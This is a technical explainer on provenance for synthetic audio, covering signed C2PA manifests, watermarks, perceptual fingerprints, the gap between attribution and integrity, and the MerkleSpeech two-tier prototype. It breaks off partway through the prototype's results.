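# Provenance for AI-generated audio: what watermarks, signed manifests and perceptual fingerprints can establish together

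## The three ways to mark audio at its source

Audio provenance is the record of where a recording came from and what people or software have done to it since. It matters more now because speech synthesis and voice conversion produce voices that listeners mistake for real ones, which makes fraud and impersonation easier. One response is to mark audio when it is made or published, so that listeners can trace it later. Publishers can do this in three ways: attach a signed record to the file, hide a signal in the sound, or keep a compact description of the sound in a registry.

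Suppose a water company uses a synthetic voice to record a thirty-second announcement telling residents not to drink the tap water until Friday, and posts the file on its website. A social platform re-encodes the file to save bandwidth. A radio station quotes eight seconds of it over background music. Someone else cuts out the word "not" and forwards the result as a voice message. Four different files now circulate, three of which carry the company's words faithfully. A person who receives one may want to know whether the company issued it and whether anyone has changed it since.

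The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that maintains an open standard for signed media records, has terms for such versions. It calls the platform's copy a "rendition", the shortened message a "derived asset" and the radio item a "composed asset". Cutting the "not" is also an "editorial transformation", because it changes the meaning.

### Provenance and detection

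A person with a suspicious recording can also ignore its history and look for traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes provenance tracking, which records a file's origin and edits, from content-based detection, which classifies the file afterwards using any traces that remain. Watermarking overlaps slightly with detection because reading a watermark requires a detector, but that detector looks for a signal someone added deliberately.

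Detection needs no cooperation from whoever made the audio, but ordinary compression disturbs the traces it relies on. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained a classifier on clean speech using 36 acoustic features, then tested it across seven channel conditions, from uncompressed audio to a telephone network. The classifier's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common) rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. Some of that rise probably comes from the thirteen unfamiliar synthesis systems in the test set, not from the codecs.

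Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) give a cleaner comparison in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* because they ran the same recordings through seven neural codecs, which are learned compressors that rebuild speech from a compact code. One published detector had an equal error rate of 1.01% on a dataset's original files but averaged 51.2% on the compressed copies, about the same as guessing. Its developers had trained it on codec output as a stand-in for fake speech, and detectors of that kind often flagged real speech that had only gone through a codec. Better training lowered the average error under neural codecs from 28.67% for earlier systems to 12.77% for the researchers' own model.

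Even a perfect detector would not help the water company's listeners much, because it would flag both the genuine announcement and the version without the "not" as synthetic.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, and the slightest change to the file gives an entirely different value. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value, so the value can stand in for the file.

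A hash on its own protects very little. As NIST points out, someone who edits a file can simply compute a fresh hash and overwrite the old one. A digital signature closes that gap. The issuer, meaning the party that publishes the audio, keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. A toy version of RSA, one of the standard signature schemes, shows how the two keys fit together. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key be 7, and suppose that the announcement's hash, shrunk to a tiny number for the example, is 4. The company signs by computing

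$$s = 4^{7} \bmod 33 = 16,$$

and anyone can check the signature with the public key:

$$16^{3} \bmod 33 = 4.$$

The result equals the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the announcement and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. A forger needs the 7 to sign the altered version. With numbers this small, the forger can find it by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which is why real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than six hundred digits.

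The check proves that the holder of a particular private key signed the file, but not who the holder is. An impostor can generate a pair of keys in a second and put the water company's name on them. To guard against this, a certificate authority verifies the company's identity, then signs a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to the company. The listener's software carries a list of authorities that it trusts, and web browsers check websites in the same way. C2PA (2025) explains that its records use an established certificate format, X.509, so that existing systems can adopt them easily. The protection depends on the authorities, which ask for different amounts of proof. NIST also notes that attackers occasionally compromise an authority and could then issue valid certificates under false names.

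### The signed manifest and its hard binding

A manifest is a signed record of statements about a media file. In the C2PA standard, also called Content Credentials, these statements are known as assertions, and they can record which tool made the recording, what edits followed and whether AI played a part. Software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with the issuer's key. A standard manifest must include a cryptographic hash of the file's content, called the hard binding, which ties the manifest to that particular file. The binding fails if any of the bytes it covers change.

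The manifest can be stored inside the audio file or in an online repository. Anyone with the right software and a trust list can check an embedded manifest without contacting the issuer or going online. A manifest can also hold details, such as a full edit history, that would not fit in a hidden signal in the sound. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of all three kinds of mark, stresses that valid provenance does not prove that content is true. If the water company tested the wrong reservoir, its signature on the announcement is still valid.

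Manifests mostly disappear during routine processing. In *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, Collomosse and Parsons (2024) wrote that every social media site routinely stripped this metadata from images. By January 2026, Young and colleagues were writing that "some" sites did so. Even if a platform preserved the manifest, re-encoding the file would break the hard binding.

### Why audio is awkward

The samples in an audio recording change almost every time it is shared. A lossy codec such as MP3, AAC or Opus discards parts of the signal that listeners are unlikely to miss and rebuilds an approximation of the rest. One channel of uncompressed CD-quality sound takes about 706 kilobits per second. An AAC file at 64 kilobits per second uses roughly an eleventh of that, and practically every decoded sample differs from the original, although the listener hears the same words.

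Other routine steps do comparable damage:

- Resampling computes new sample values at new points in time.
- A telephone line often works at 8,000 samples per second, which cannot represent any frequency above 4 kHz. For a speech recording at 16,000 samples per second, the upper half of the spectrum is gone. In the channels that Sukhdeve and colleagues tested, the G.711 and GSM codecs and the public telephone network were narrow in this way, while G.722 and Opus kept the wider band.
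- Trimming ten milliseconds from the start leaves the remaining samples intact but moves each of them 160 places at that higher rate, which can throw off any tool that counts from the beginning of the file.
- Mixing adds music or another voice to every sample it overlaps.

Codecs add a short delay, which causes some of the same misalignment as trimming. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, a benchmark of openly available tools, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) aligned each compressed clip with its original before trying to read the watermark. They point out that someone with only the received file cannot do this, and they tested separately without alignment.

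A broken hard binding also makes the manifest harder to recover if a platform has stripped it. The hash cannot be used to find the manifest in a repository, because the platform's copy has a different hash from the original, as Collomosse and Parsons observe of re-encoded images. A soft binding avoids this problem by linking the manifest to the sound instead of the bytes, through either a watermark or a fingerprint. Because a soft binding can survive re-encoding, it cannot prove that a file is unchanged, and the C2PA standard forbids using it as a hard binding.

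### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that a detector can find. Cao (2025), in *Watermarking for AI Content Detection*, describes the usual scheme with three functions. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ takes the original audio $c$, a secret key $k$ and a message $m$, and produces the marked audio $c_w$. A decoder $\mathcal{D}$ tries to recover the message from the marked audio. A verification function $\mathcal{V}$ then decides whether the recovered message $\hat{m}$ is a valid watermark, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

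$$c_w = \mathcal{E}(c, k, m), \qquad \hat{m} = \mathcal{D}(c_w, k), \qquad \mathcal{V}(m, \hat{m}) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The message a watermark carries is called its payload. The bit error rate is the share of payload bits that are decoded incorrectly, and a robust watermark keeps that rate low after compression or cropping. A fragile watermark breaks under mild changes, so it can be used to detect tampering. If platforms are certain to re-encode the audio, though, a fragile watermark would flag nearly every legitimate copy as tampered with.

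Watermark payloads are small. Of the audio tools that Kazempourradi and colleagues measured, AudioSeal and WavMark carried 16 bits in the tested versions, SilentCipher carried 40, and Perth carried none, signalling only that a mark is present. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 distinct identifiers. A modern digital signature takes around 512 bits, so the payload can't hold a signature or a manifest. Instead, it usually holds an identifier that is used to look up the manifest in a repository.

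The operator determines who can read the watermark. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as the operator's own staff can read; restricted watermarks, which the operator licenses to trusted parties such as journalists; and public watermarks, which anyone can detect. The issuer also has to embed the mark before release, because it can't add one to copies already in circulation.

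Neural codecs are a particular threat to watermarks. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes a direct conflict between the two, because a watermark has to be inaudible and a neural codec discards what it does not need for a faithful-sounding copy. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) report that denoisers, another everyday form of processing, also defeat existing watermarks that developers apply after generation. Both papers propose sturdier designs.

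### Fingerprints

A perceptual fingerprint is a compact description that software computes from the sound itself, adding nothing to the audio. Similar recordings have similar fingerprints. The issuer or a service stores the fingerprint in a registry, and to check a recording, someone computes its fingerprint and searches for a close match. The audfprint tool, which Kazempourradi and colleagues included in their benchmark, picks out peaks in the spectrum as landmarks and counts how many match a stored recording at a single time offset. It copes well with trimming because cutting the start of a clip changes the offset but not the spacing between the later landmarks.

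Fingerprinting embeds nothing in the file, so a broadcaster can fingerprint an archive that goes back decades, and a platform has nothing to strip. However, it requires a registry that someone must build, keep running and let others query. Collomosse and Parsons note that software can't tell whether a file without metadata ever had any, so if it relied on fingerprints alone, it would have to send a query for every unlabelled item a user came across. They regard that as a problem of both scale and privacy. Detecting a watermark would show the software that a lookup is worthwhile.

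| Mark | What is stored, and where | Who can check it | What it needs in advance | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Signed statements and a hash, in the file or a repository | Anyone with the file, the software and a trust list | A private key and a certificate | Platforms strip it; re-encoding breaks the hard binding |
| Watermark | A few bits in the sound, often pointing to a repository | Whoever has the detector | Embedding before release | Neural codecs, denoisers, heavy compression, deliberate removal |
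| Perceptual fingerprint | A compact description of the sound, in a registry | Whoever can query the registry | An entry in the registry | Large edits move the value too far; the registry closes or returns the wrong entry |

### False matches

A false match occurs when a check ties audio to an issuer or manifest it does not belong to. With a secure signature scheme and an honest certificate authority, the risk is negligible. With soft bindings the risk can be calculated, and for fingerprints it grows with the registry. If a comparison between two unrelated recordings wrongly reports a match once in ten million times, a search through a million entries will produce a false match for about one query in ten, because it makes a million comparisons. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore put the tolerable rate for a service with millions of entries at one in ten million per comparison or lower.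 Young and colleagues recommend that a person review potential fingerprint matches.

For a watermark the danger is that unmarked audio happens to decode to somebody's payload. If each decoded bit is as good as a coin toss, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ bits agree with one expected payload is

$$P(k,n) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} 2^{-n}.$$

Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold so that this chance is at most one in a million. A 16-bit payload cannot meet that target even when every bit agrees, since $2^{-16}$ is about 15 in a million. With 40 bits, the formula gives a threshold of 35, so up to five bits can be wrong. The formula applies only when the verifier is checking for one known payload. If a service has assigned all 65,536 identifiers that 16 bits allow, any garbled reading will match someone's manifest.

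In a remedy that Collomosse and Parsons designed for images, the issuer stores a fingerprint of the content inside the signed manifest. Software reads the identifier from the watermark, fetches the corresponding manifest, and compares the stored fingerprint with one it computes from the copy being checked. The comparison should fail if the identifier led to an unrelated manifest.

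## Why attribution and integrity are different claims

An app that checks the water company's announcement might report its result in a single word, "verified". Any of four propositions could lie behind that word:

1. The issuer signed this manifest.
2. This audio points to that manifest.
3. This audio is what the issuer committed to.
4. What the audio says is true.

Attribution and integrity each need their own evidence. A valid signature and a trusted certificate support the claim that a company signed the manifest. An identifier read from a watermark, or a close match in a fingerprint registry, supports the claim that the audio is linked to that manifest. To establish that the audio matches what the company signed, software has to compare it with something covered by the signature, such as a hash or a fingerprint. No check on the file can show whether a statement in the audio, such as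 a warning that tap water is unsafe, is true.

Attribution is the claim that the audio comes from the company, whether or not someone altered it later. It depends on the signed manifest, the pointer, and the easily overlooked assumption that only the company could have put the pointer there. Integrity is the claim that the audio is unchanged since the company committed to it, and it depends on the comparison.

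### When the signature covers the bytes

Textbook cryptography rarely has to separate attribution from integrity. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the absence of unauthorised or accidental change, and data origin authentication as confirmation that data came from the claimed source. Shirey adds that nobody can verify the origin of altered data.

An ordinary signature check shows why. Let $x$ be the file that the company published and $\sigma$ its signature on the hash of $x$. A listener who receives a file $y$ computes

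$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(y), \sigma),$$

where $pk$ is the company's public key and $H$ is the hash function. If the result is "valid", the company signed the hash of $y$, and since nobody can find a second file with the same hash, $y$ must be the published file. A single calculation has established who issued the file and that it is unchanged. If the result is "invalid", the listener has learned neither. The platform's faithful re-encoded copy fails in exactly the same way as a recording that a stranger made from scratch.

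A valid result does not show that a recording is accurate or recent. Shirey uses "data integrity" to mean only that the values have not changed, treats the correctness of the information as a separate property, and notes that authenticated data may date from any time in the past. If the company issued a similar warning last year, someone could repost that file this week and it would pass every check. Collomosse and Parsons cite human rights organisations that attribute most visual misinformation to this kind of deception, in which unaltered images are presented in a false context. The manifest can include a date, but it helps only listeners who see it.

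### When a watermark leads to the signature

Once a platform has stripped the manifest and re-encoded the file, the software has to reach the signed manifest $M$ through the watermark instead:

$$y \;\xrightarrow{\text{decode}}\; \text{identifier} \;\xrightarrow{\text{look up}}\; M \;\xrightarrow{\text{verify}}\; \text{valid or invalid}.$$

The audio affects only the decoding step, so any two recordings that decode to the same identifier lead to the same manifest and the same result when its signature is checked. The signature no longer covers the sound the listener hears, only the manifest.

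Robust watermarking widens this gap by design. Developers want an AAC copy, a telephone-quality copy and a radio excerpt to decode to the same identifier, even though the three files share hardly any samples. The signature check cannot tell these files apart, or distinguish any of them from a copy with different words. To test integrity as well, a scheme must add a comparison with the sound. Ono (2026) does this in *MerkleSpeech*, where the watermark is only a pointer and the signed record commits to fingerprints of the speech.

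### Three tests of integrity

How much a comparison can detect depends on how it works. Shirey's extreme example is a single parity bit, which records whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones. It detects any odd number of flipped bits but misses any even number.

For audio, three comparisons matter. Let $F$ be a perceptual fingerprint of 256 bits, the length that Ono uses, and let $d$ count the bits in which two fingerprints differ. The tests are

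$$\begin{aligned}
\text{equal bytes:} \quad & H(y) = H(x),\\
\text{equal fingerprints:} \quad & F(y) = F(x),\\
\text{close fingerprints:} \quad & d(F(y), F(x)) \le \tau,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

The equal-bytes test is the hard binding in a C2PA manifest. The equal-fingerprints test also requires an exact match, so similar fingerprints fail it. Some schemes enforce this by signing a cryptographic hash of the fingerprint instead of the fingerprint itself. Fingerprints that differ by one bit then have hashes as different as those of unrelated fingerprints, so the software cannot detect a near match.

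A short calculation shows how much tolerance disappears. Suppose that re-encoding flips each bit of the fingerprint independently with probability $p$. One bit stays the same with probability $1-p$, and all 256 stay the same with probability

$$(1-p)^{256}.$$

The table compares this with the close-fingerprints test at a threshold of 20 bits.

| Flip rate per bit | Average number of flipped bits | Chance of equal fingerprints | Chance of a difference of 20 bits or fewer |
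|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.05 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 12.8 | 0.0002% | 98% |

At a flip rate of 1%, the fingerprint of the re-encoded copy is 99% correct but still fails the equality test about twelve times in thirteen. Longer recordings fail more often if the software divides them into short chunks and checks each one. The thirty-second announcement contains fifteen two-second chunks, and even at a flip rate of 0.1%, the chance that all fifteen pass is only 2%.

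The formula assumes that bits flip independently. Neighbouring bits often depend on the same part of the spectrum, so real flips probably cluster, which leaves more fingerprints unchanged than the formula predicts. In the extreme case where all 256 bits flip together or not at all, a 1% flip rate would leave 99% of fingerprints unchanged. The formula therefore shows how quickly tolerance can vanish, but the actual rate for a particular fingerprint and codec has to be measured.

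*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that stays exactly equal under harmless changes as the ideal for images, and notes that existing schemes already achieve this for re-encoding. But no fingerprint can stay equal under every small change and still detect a change in meaning. Imagine a thousand recordings that fade gradually from "until Friday" to "until Tuesday", each barely different from the one before. If every neighbouring pair had equal fingerprints, the first and last recordings would too, and the test would miss the changed deadline. To detect it, the fingerprint must change somewhere along the chain, so a recording next to that point can fail the test after a trivial change.

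Close fingerprints avoid this trap because many small differences can add up to a large one, but the designer has to decide how much difference to allow. With a threshold of 20 bits, about $3 \times 10^{29}$ different fingerprints count as a match for the original. That is a tiny fraction of the $2^{256}$ possible values, so unrelated speech will almost never match by accident, though a slightly edited version of the original speech may well match.

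### One announcement, four cases

Suppose that on Monday the company publishes its warning, "you can not drink the tap water until Friday", as part of the thirty-second recording. A watermark runs through the whole recording and points to a signed manifest, which contains a hash of the bytes and a fingerprint. Four files then reach listeners:

- the untouched original;
- a platform's re-encoded copy;
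- a copy in which someone has used a cloned voice to replace "Friday" with "Tuesday";
- a wholly different recording, "the tap water is perfectly safe", onto which someone has copied the company's watermark.

| File | Equal bytes | Watermark points to the manifest | Signature on the manifest | Equal fingerprints | Close fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Yes | Yes | Valid | Yes | Yes |
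| Re-encoded | No | Yes, if the mark survives the codec | Valid | Rarely, at a flip rate of 1% | Yes |
| One word replaced | No | Yes | Valid | No | Depends on how much audio one fingerprint covers |
| Watermark copied onto other speech | No | Yes | Valid | No | No |

The signature column is the same in every row. An app that showed "verified" based on the watermark and the signature would show it for all four files, including one that the company never made. For that file, the attribution is false. The manifest is genuine and the audio does point to it, but somebody else added the pointer. Collomosse and Parsons expect such copying with open image watermarks, because anyone can read and write them without a secret key.

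Adding the equal-fingerprints test catches the forgery, but the last three rows now usually give the same results: pointer found, signature valid, fingerprint different. A listener cannot tell from these whether a platform compressed the file, a prankster changed the deadline or a stranger made the whole recording.

The close-fingerprints test can separate harmless compression from unrelated speech, since two unrelated fingerprints differ in about 128 of 256 bits. A single replaced word is harder to detect. For a rough estimate, suppose that the bits describe equal stretches of time and that replacing a stretch flips half of its bits. If one fingerprint covers all thirty seconds, "Friday", which lasts about half a second, accounts for about four bits, and replacing it flips two. Re-encoding at a 1% flip rate changes between two and three. Replacing the word therefore changes fewer bits than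 compression does, so any threshold that reliably accepts the compressed copy will also accept the altered one.

Shorter chunks make edits much easier to detect. If 256 bits describe two seconds of audio, half a second accounts for 64 of them, and replacing it flips about 32, well above a threshold of 20. But a forger can choose a shorter edit. Changing "you can not drink" to "you can now drink" might replace only a fifth of a second and flip about 13 of the 256 bits, as many as ordinary processing flips when it changes 5% of them.

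### Why a mark that survives edits invites forgery

The same conflict appears in watermarks themselves, and Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) state it formally in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content. They call a watermark unforgeable if no efficient attacker without the embedding key can produce content that passes the detector, except by copying the watermarked model's earlier output verbatim. They describe unforgeability as "fundamentally incompatible with robustness".

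A robust detector must accept every copy $t(x)$ of a marked recording $x$ that results from a small edit $t$ in some set $T$. If even one edit in $T$ reverses the meaning, an attacker can apply it to a genuine recording and the detector will accept the result. The attacker needs no key and no understanding of the watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this attack on marked text under its usual name, piggyback spoofing.

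An audio watermark detector responds to a signal rather than to meaning, so $T$ cannot be chosen to contain only harmless edits. A telephone line removes half the spectrum of a speech recording but leaves the warning intact. Swapping "not" for "now" changes only a fraction of a second but reverses the warning. A mark that survives the telephone line will normally survive the swap too, because most of the marked audio is still there.

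Zhao and colleagues avoid the incompatibility by running two tests on the same marked content. A robust test finds the content, and an exact test is used to accuse a model's owner of having produced it. They call the exact test "Attribute", which is confusing because it fails after any change and so establishes integrity as well as origin. The water company would want the exact test if someone blamed it for the "Tuesday" recording.

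*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) gives a construction of this kind for text, with one watermark and two detectors. The robust detector tolerates deletions or randomly changed symbols. The other uses a public key to verify a digital signature hidden in the text. The paper proves that forging a text that passes the second detector requires forging the signature.

### Fragile, semi-fragile and robust marks

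Engineers worked on this problem long before synthetic voices became convincing. *Authentication with Distortion Criteria*, a paper by Martinian, Wornell and Chen submitted in 2002 and revised until 2005, divides the existing systems into two families. Some embedded a fragile watermark that the checking software already knew, and measured tampering by the damage to it. Others extracted the important features of the content, compressed them and embedded them in the content with a robust watermark. The checking software then recovered those features and compared them with the features of the copy. This "self-embedding" is closely related to a content-based signature, in which the issuer signs a description of the content instead of its bytes. A fingerprint inside a signed manifest follows the same principle.

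In the paper's own proposal, the designer first specifies which edits should pass, using a statistical description called the reference channel. The designer does not try to predict what an attacker will do, because any edit outside the reference channel should fail. If the edits fall within it, the decoder returns a reconstruction of the original that is free of the editor's changes.

In this model, tolerating changes to the content requires the author to alter it before publication. In the simplest example, the content is a string of random bits and the reference channel flips a fraction $p$ of them. If $p = 0$, the system reduces to an ordinary digital signature and the author need not alter the content. If $p$ is greater than zero and the author alters nothing, the decoder can do no better than guess each bit. If the author changes a fraction $p$ of the bits before publication, the decoder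 can recover a version in which only a fraction $p$ of the bits are wrong.

Unlike a watermark detector, a decoder like this could give the listener an approximation of the company's recording, with "Friday" in it, to compare with the received copy. This would work if the edit fell within the reference channel. The model is still far from real speech, because audio is not a string of random bits and the reference channel measures how much an editor changed, not which words the changes affected.

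Semi-fragile watermarks are designed to survive compression but break under manipulation. *DeepForgeSeal*, a 2025 paper on marking images against deepfakes, points out their main advantage, which is that a broken mark signals tampering directly, with no need to compare the image with a source. One system it describes, WaterLo, uses a mark that disappears only in the manipulated regions, which shows where the image was changed. However, a missing mark doesn't prove tampering, because the content may never have had one.

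Pairing a fragile mark with a robust one removes that ambiguity. In SepMark, an image system that *All in One* (2026) describes, a single watermark has a semi-fragile decoder for detecting manipulation and a robust decoder for tracing the source. Feng and colleagues embed two separate signals in text. If $z_r$ is the strength of the robust signal, $z_f$ the strength of the fragile one, and $\tau_r$ and $\tau_f$ their thresholds, the verdict is

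$$\begin{cases}
\text{intact} & \text{if } z_r > \tau_r \text{ and } z_f > \tau_f,\\
\text{tampered} & \text{if } z_r > \tau_r \text{ and } z_f \le \tau_f,\\
\text{no watermark} & \text{if } z_r \le \tau_r.
\end{cases}$$

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Both signals influence the choice of each token using a secret key and the text before it, but they depend on different amounts of that text. In the experiments, the robust signal depended only on the previous token, so replacing a word disturbed it in just a couple of places. The fragile signal depended on all the preceding text, so the same replacement disturbed it from that point to the end. With false alarms held to 1%, this method's tampering detection rate was over 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single-signal watermark, and it attributed text no less reliably.

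That is good evidence that separating the two claims works, but text has an advantage over audio. Before computing either signal, the software puts the text into a standard form by removing invisible characters and collapsing extra spaces. Two copies that look the same to a reader then become the same string, so "intact" has an exact meaning. Sound has no comparable standard form, so an audio system must use a fingerprint and a threshold instead.

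### Marks that are robust and provably hard to forge

A different way out is to change the definition of forgery. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, count a text as forged only if it is far from everything the watermarked model has produced. They begin with a rule $\Phi$ that decides whether two texts are close. If $Q$ is the set of outputs that an attacker has seen, their scheme guarantees that, for any text $y$ the attacker can efficiently produce,

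$$\mathrm{Ver}(vk, y) = 1 \iff \Phi(y, x) = 1 \text{ for some } x \in Q,$$

except with negligible probability. Here $\mathrm{Ver}$ is the detector and $vk$ the key it uses, which the owner can make public. Read from right to left, the statement is robustness: close copies pass. Read from left to right, it is unforgeability: only close copies pass.

The construction relies on a property-preserving hash, which compresses a text while keeping enough information to show whether two texts were close. An ordinary cryptographic hash loses that information, so hashing a fingerprint destroys its tolerance of small changes. Lin and colleagues show that adding a property-preserving hash to any standard signature scheme gives a signature that still verifies on nearby messages. They work out the construction for substituted symbols, which suits text better than audio, where re-encoding changes nearly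 every sample.

In the water company example, a guarantee of this form would rule out the copied watermark, because the forged announcement is far from anything the company issued. It would not rule out the replaced word, because "until Tuesday" is close to "until Friday" under any rule that only counts changes. The altered version would pass and, under this definition, would not even be a forgery. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no single closeness rule is likely to suit every decision about attribution. They add an algorithm that recovers the original passage someone copied, so that a person can see what changed and decide who is responsible for it.

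Fairoze and colleagues prove a related result for images and say that it extends to audio. The issuer computes an embedding $e$, which is a kind of perceptual fingerprint, signs it, and hides both $e$ and the signature $\sigma$ in the image with a robust watermark. To check a copy, the software extracts $e$ and $\sigma$ and computes a fresh embedding $e'$ from the copy. The copy passes if

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, e, \sigma) = \text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Compare}(e, e') = \text{true}.$$

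To pass the check with a forged image, an attacker must either forge the signature or find a different image whose embedding is close enough to $e$. If both are infeasible, the scheme is unforgeable. Anyone can run the check, and the mark survives every transformation that both the watermark and the embedding survive. The argument for unforgeability works only if a forgery means an image outside the permitted transformations, which is how the paper defines a collision between embeddings. The definition of forgery in the paper's main text is broader and counts any changed image that passes, which would include a harmless re-encoded copy.

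The proof assumes that such collisions are hard to find, but they are easy to find for current image models. Fairoze and colleagues measured how well several models separated altered copies of an image from different images, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One of the best models scored 0.986 on ordinary images. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 parts in 255, it scored 0.057, so it usually ranked different images as more alike than true copies. The scheme therefore still needs a fingerprint that resists such attacks.

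Capacity is a second obstacle. The watermark has to hold both the signature and the embedding, but audio payloads are too small for even the signature. Text watermarks have a similar problem. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) describes an unforgeable mark that anyone can check, but embedding a whole signature takes many tokens and the mark is easy to remove. As of October 2026, no cryptographic watermark for text was robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once, according to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026).

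Fairoze and colleagues suggest storing the signature and the embedding in a database and hiding only a reference to them in the image, but the check then fails whenever the database is offline.

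## A two-tier scheme for speech, and what its experiment measured

Ono's MerkleSpeech, a prototype from February 2026, also keeps the signature in an online repository and hides only a reference to it in the sound. The software divides speech into two-second chunks, then marks and checks each one separately, so it produces a timeline of results instead of a single result for the whole file.

The scheme checks each chunk at two tiers. The attribution tier requires a readable watermark that leads to a manifest with a valid signature. The integrity tier also requires the chunk's fingerprint to match, bit for bit, the one the issuer committed to. Ono ran both tiers on the same processed recordings, so the experiment directly measures how often chunks pass the attribution tier but fail the integrity tier.

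### Enrolling a recording

Suppose the water company enrols its 30-second announcement before posting it. The software cuts the recording into fifteen chunks and computes a 256-bit fingerprint for each. The prototype's fingerprint starts from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the spectrum's overall shape. To compute them, the software measures the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as the human ear separates pitches, takes logarithms, and condenses the results into a few numbers with a cosine transform. It then uses a fixed random matrix to project those numbers onto the 256 bits.

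Next, the software hashes each fingerprint. In outline, the hash for chunk $i$ is

$$\ell_i = H(f_i \,\|\, m_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the fingerprint, $m_i$ is identifying metadata, and $\|$ means that one string follows the other. These hashes become the leaves of a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses them all into a single value called the root. The company signs the root with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. It then uploads a manifest containing the root, the signature and the settings that a verifier needs to compute the same fingerprints.

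The watermark payload in each chunk contains a random identifier for the recording, the chunk's index (its position in the sequence) and some smaller fields, which may include part of the root. These fields total 196 to 236 bits, which MerkleSpeech must fit into every two seconds of speech.

The software packs the payload into 32 bytes and adds 8 Reed–Solomon check bytes, which make it possible to repair up to four wrong bytes among the forty. It embeds the resulting 320 bits using quantisation index modulation, which slightly adjusts the strength of selected frequency components. In a simplified example, even numbers stand for 0 and odd numbers for 1. If a component has the value 4.3, the software moves it to 5 to hide a 1 or to 4 to hide a 0. The decoder rounds the received value to the nearest whole number, so a disturbance smaller than half the spacing between values does not change the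 decoded bit. Wider spacing tolerates more noise but changes the sound more.

Ono notes that any sufficiently robust watermark with enough capacity per chunk could replace this one. That condition is hard to meet in practice, because the learned watermarks that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested carry at most 40 bits.

### The tree and its proofs

A small example shows how the tree works. An eight-second recording has four chunks and so four leaves. The software hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the two results together to get the root:

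$$R = H\big(\,H(\ell_0 \,\|\, \ell_1)\;\|\;H(\ell_2 \,\|\, \ell_3)\,\big).$$

To check chunk 2, a verifier computes $\ell_2$ from the received audio. The repository supplies the inclusion proof, which consists of the two hashes $\ell_3$ and $H(\ell_0 \| \ell_1)$. The verifier combines these with $\ell_2$ to calculate $R$ and compares the result with the signed root. If the fingerprint of chunk 2 has changed at all, the two roots won't match.

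*RFC 9162*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) specification for public logs of website certificates, also uses Merkle trees. It adds one prefix byte before hashing a leaf and a different one before hashing a pair of nodes, so that an attacker cannot pass off a value from the middle of the tree as a leaf.

Each level of the tree halves the number of nodes, so each proof for a recording with $n$ chunks contains about $\log_2 n$ hashes, rounded up. A proof for the fifteen-chunk announcement contains four hashes. An hour of speech has 1,800 chunks, so each proof contains eleven hashes and takes 352 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

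The company could instead sign every chunk separately. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, so the evidence for a single chunk would be smaller than eleven hashes. The tree's advantage is that the company uses its private key once per recording and gets one signed value for the whole sequence.

Speed used to be a stronger reason for using trees. In *Digital Signatures for Flows and Multicasts*, Wong and Lam (1999) used them to sign streams of network packets. On their 300 MHz computer, one 512-bit RSA signature took 12.7 milliseconds, and building a tree for sixteen packets added only 0.21 milliseconds. The average time was therefore about 0.8 milliseconds per packet, roughly one-sixteenth of the time needed to sign each packet separately.

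### Checking a received copy

For each chunk of a received file, the verifier goes through five steps:

1. Decode the watermark and repair any errors in the payload.
2. Use the identifier to find the manifest in the repository.
3. Verify the issuer's signature on the manifest.
4. Compute a fresh fingerprint from the received audio.
5. Use the inclusion proof to check that this fingerprint belongs to the signed tree.

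A chunk that gets through step 3 passes the attribution tier, and one that gets through step 5 also passes the integrity tier. The timeline attaches a reason code to every failure, so an app can tell a chunk with no readable watermark from one whose fingerprint is not in the tree.

The repository must be available unless the verifier has already saved the manifest and proofs. Ono accepts this dependence because it allows a smaller payload.

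### Results on unprocessed speech

Ono tested the prototype on part of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. This part holds 2,620 recordings, about 5.4 hours in total. Ono enrolled 200 of them, which produced 695 chunks. When the marked audio was unaltered, 694 of those chunks passed both tiers.

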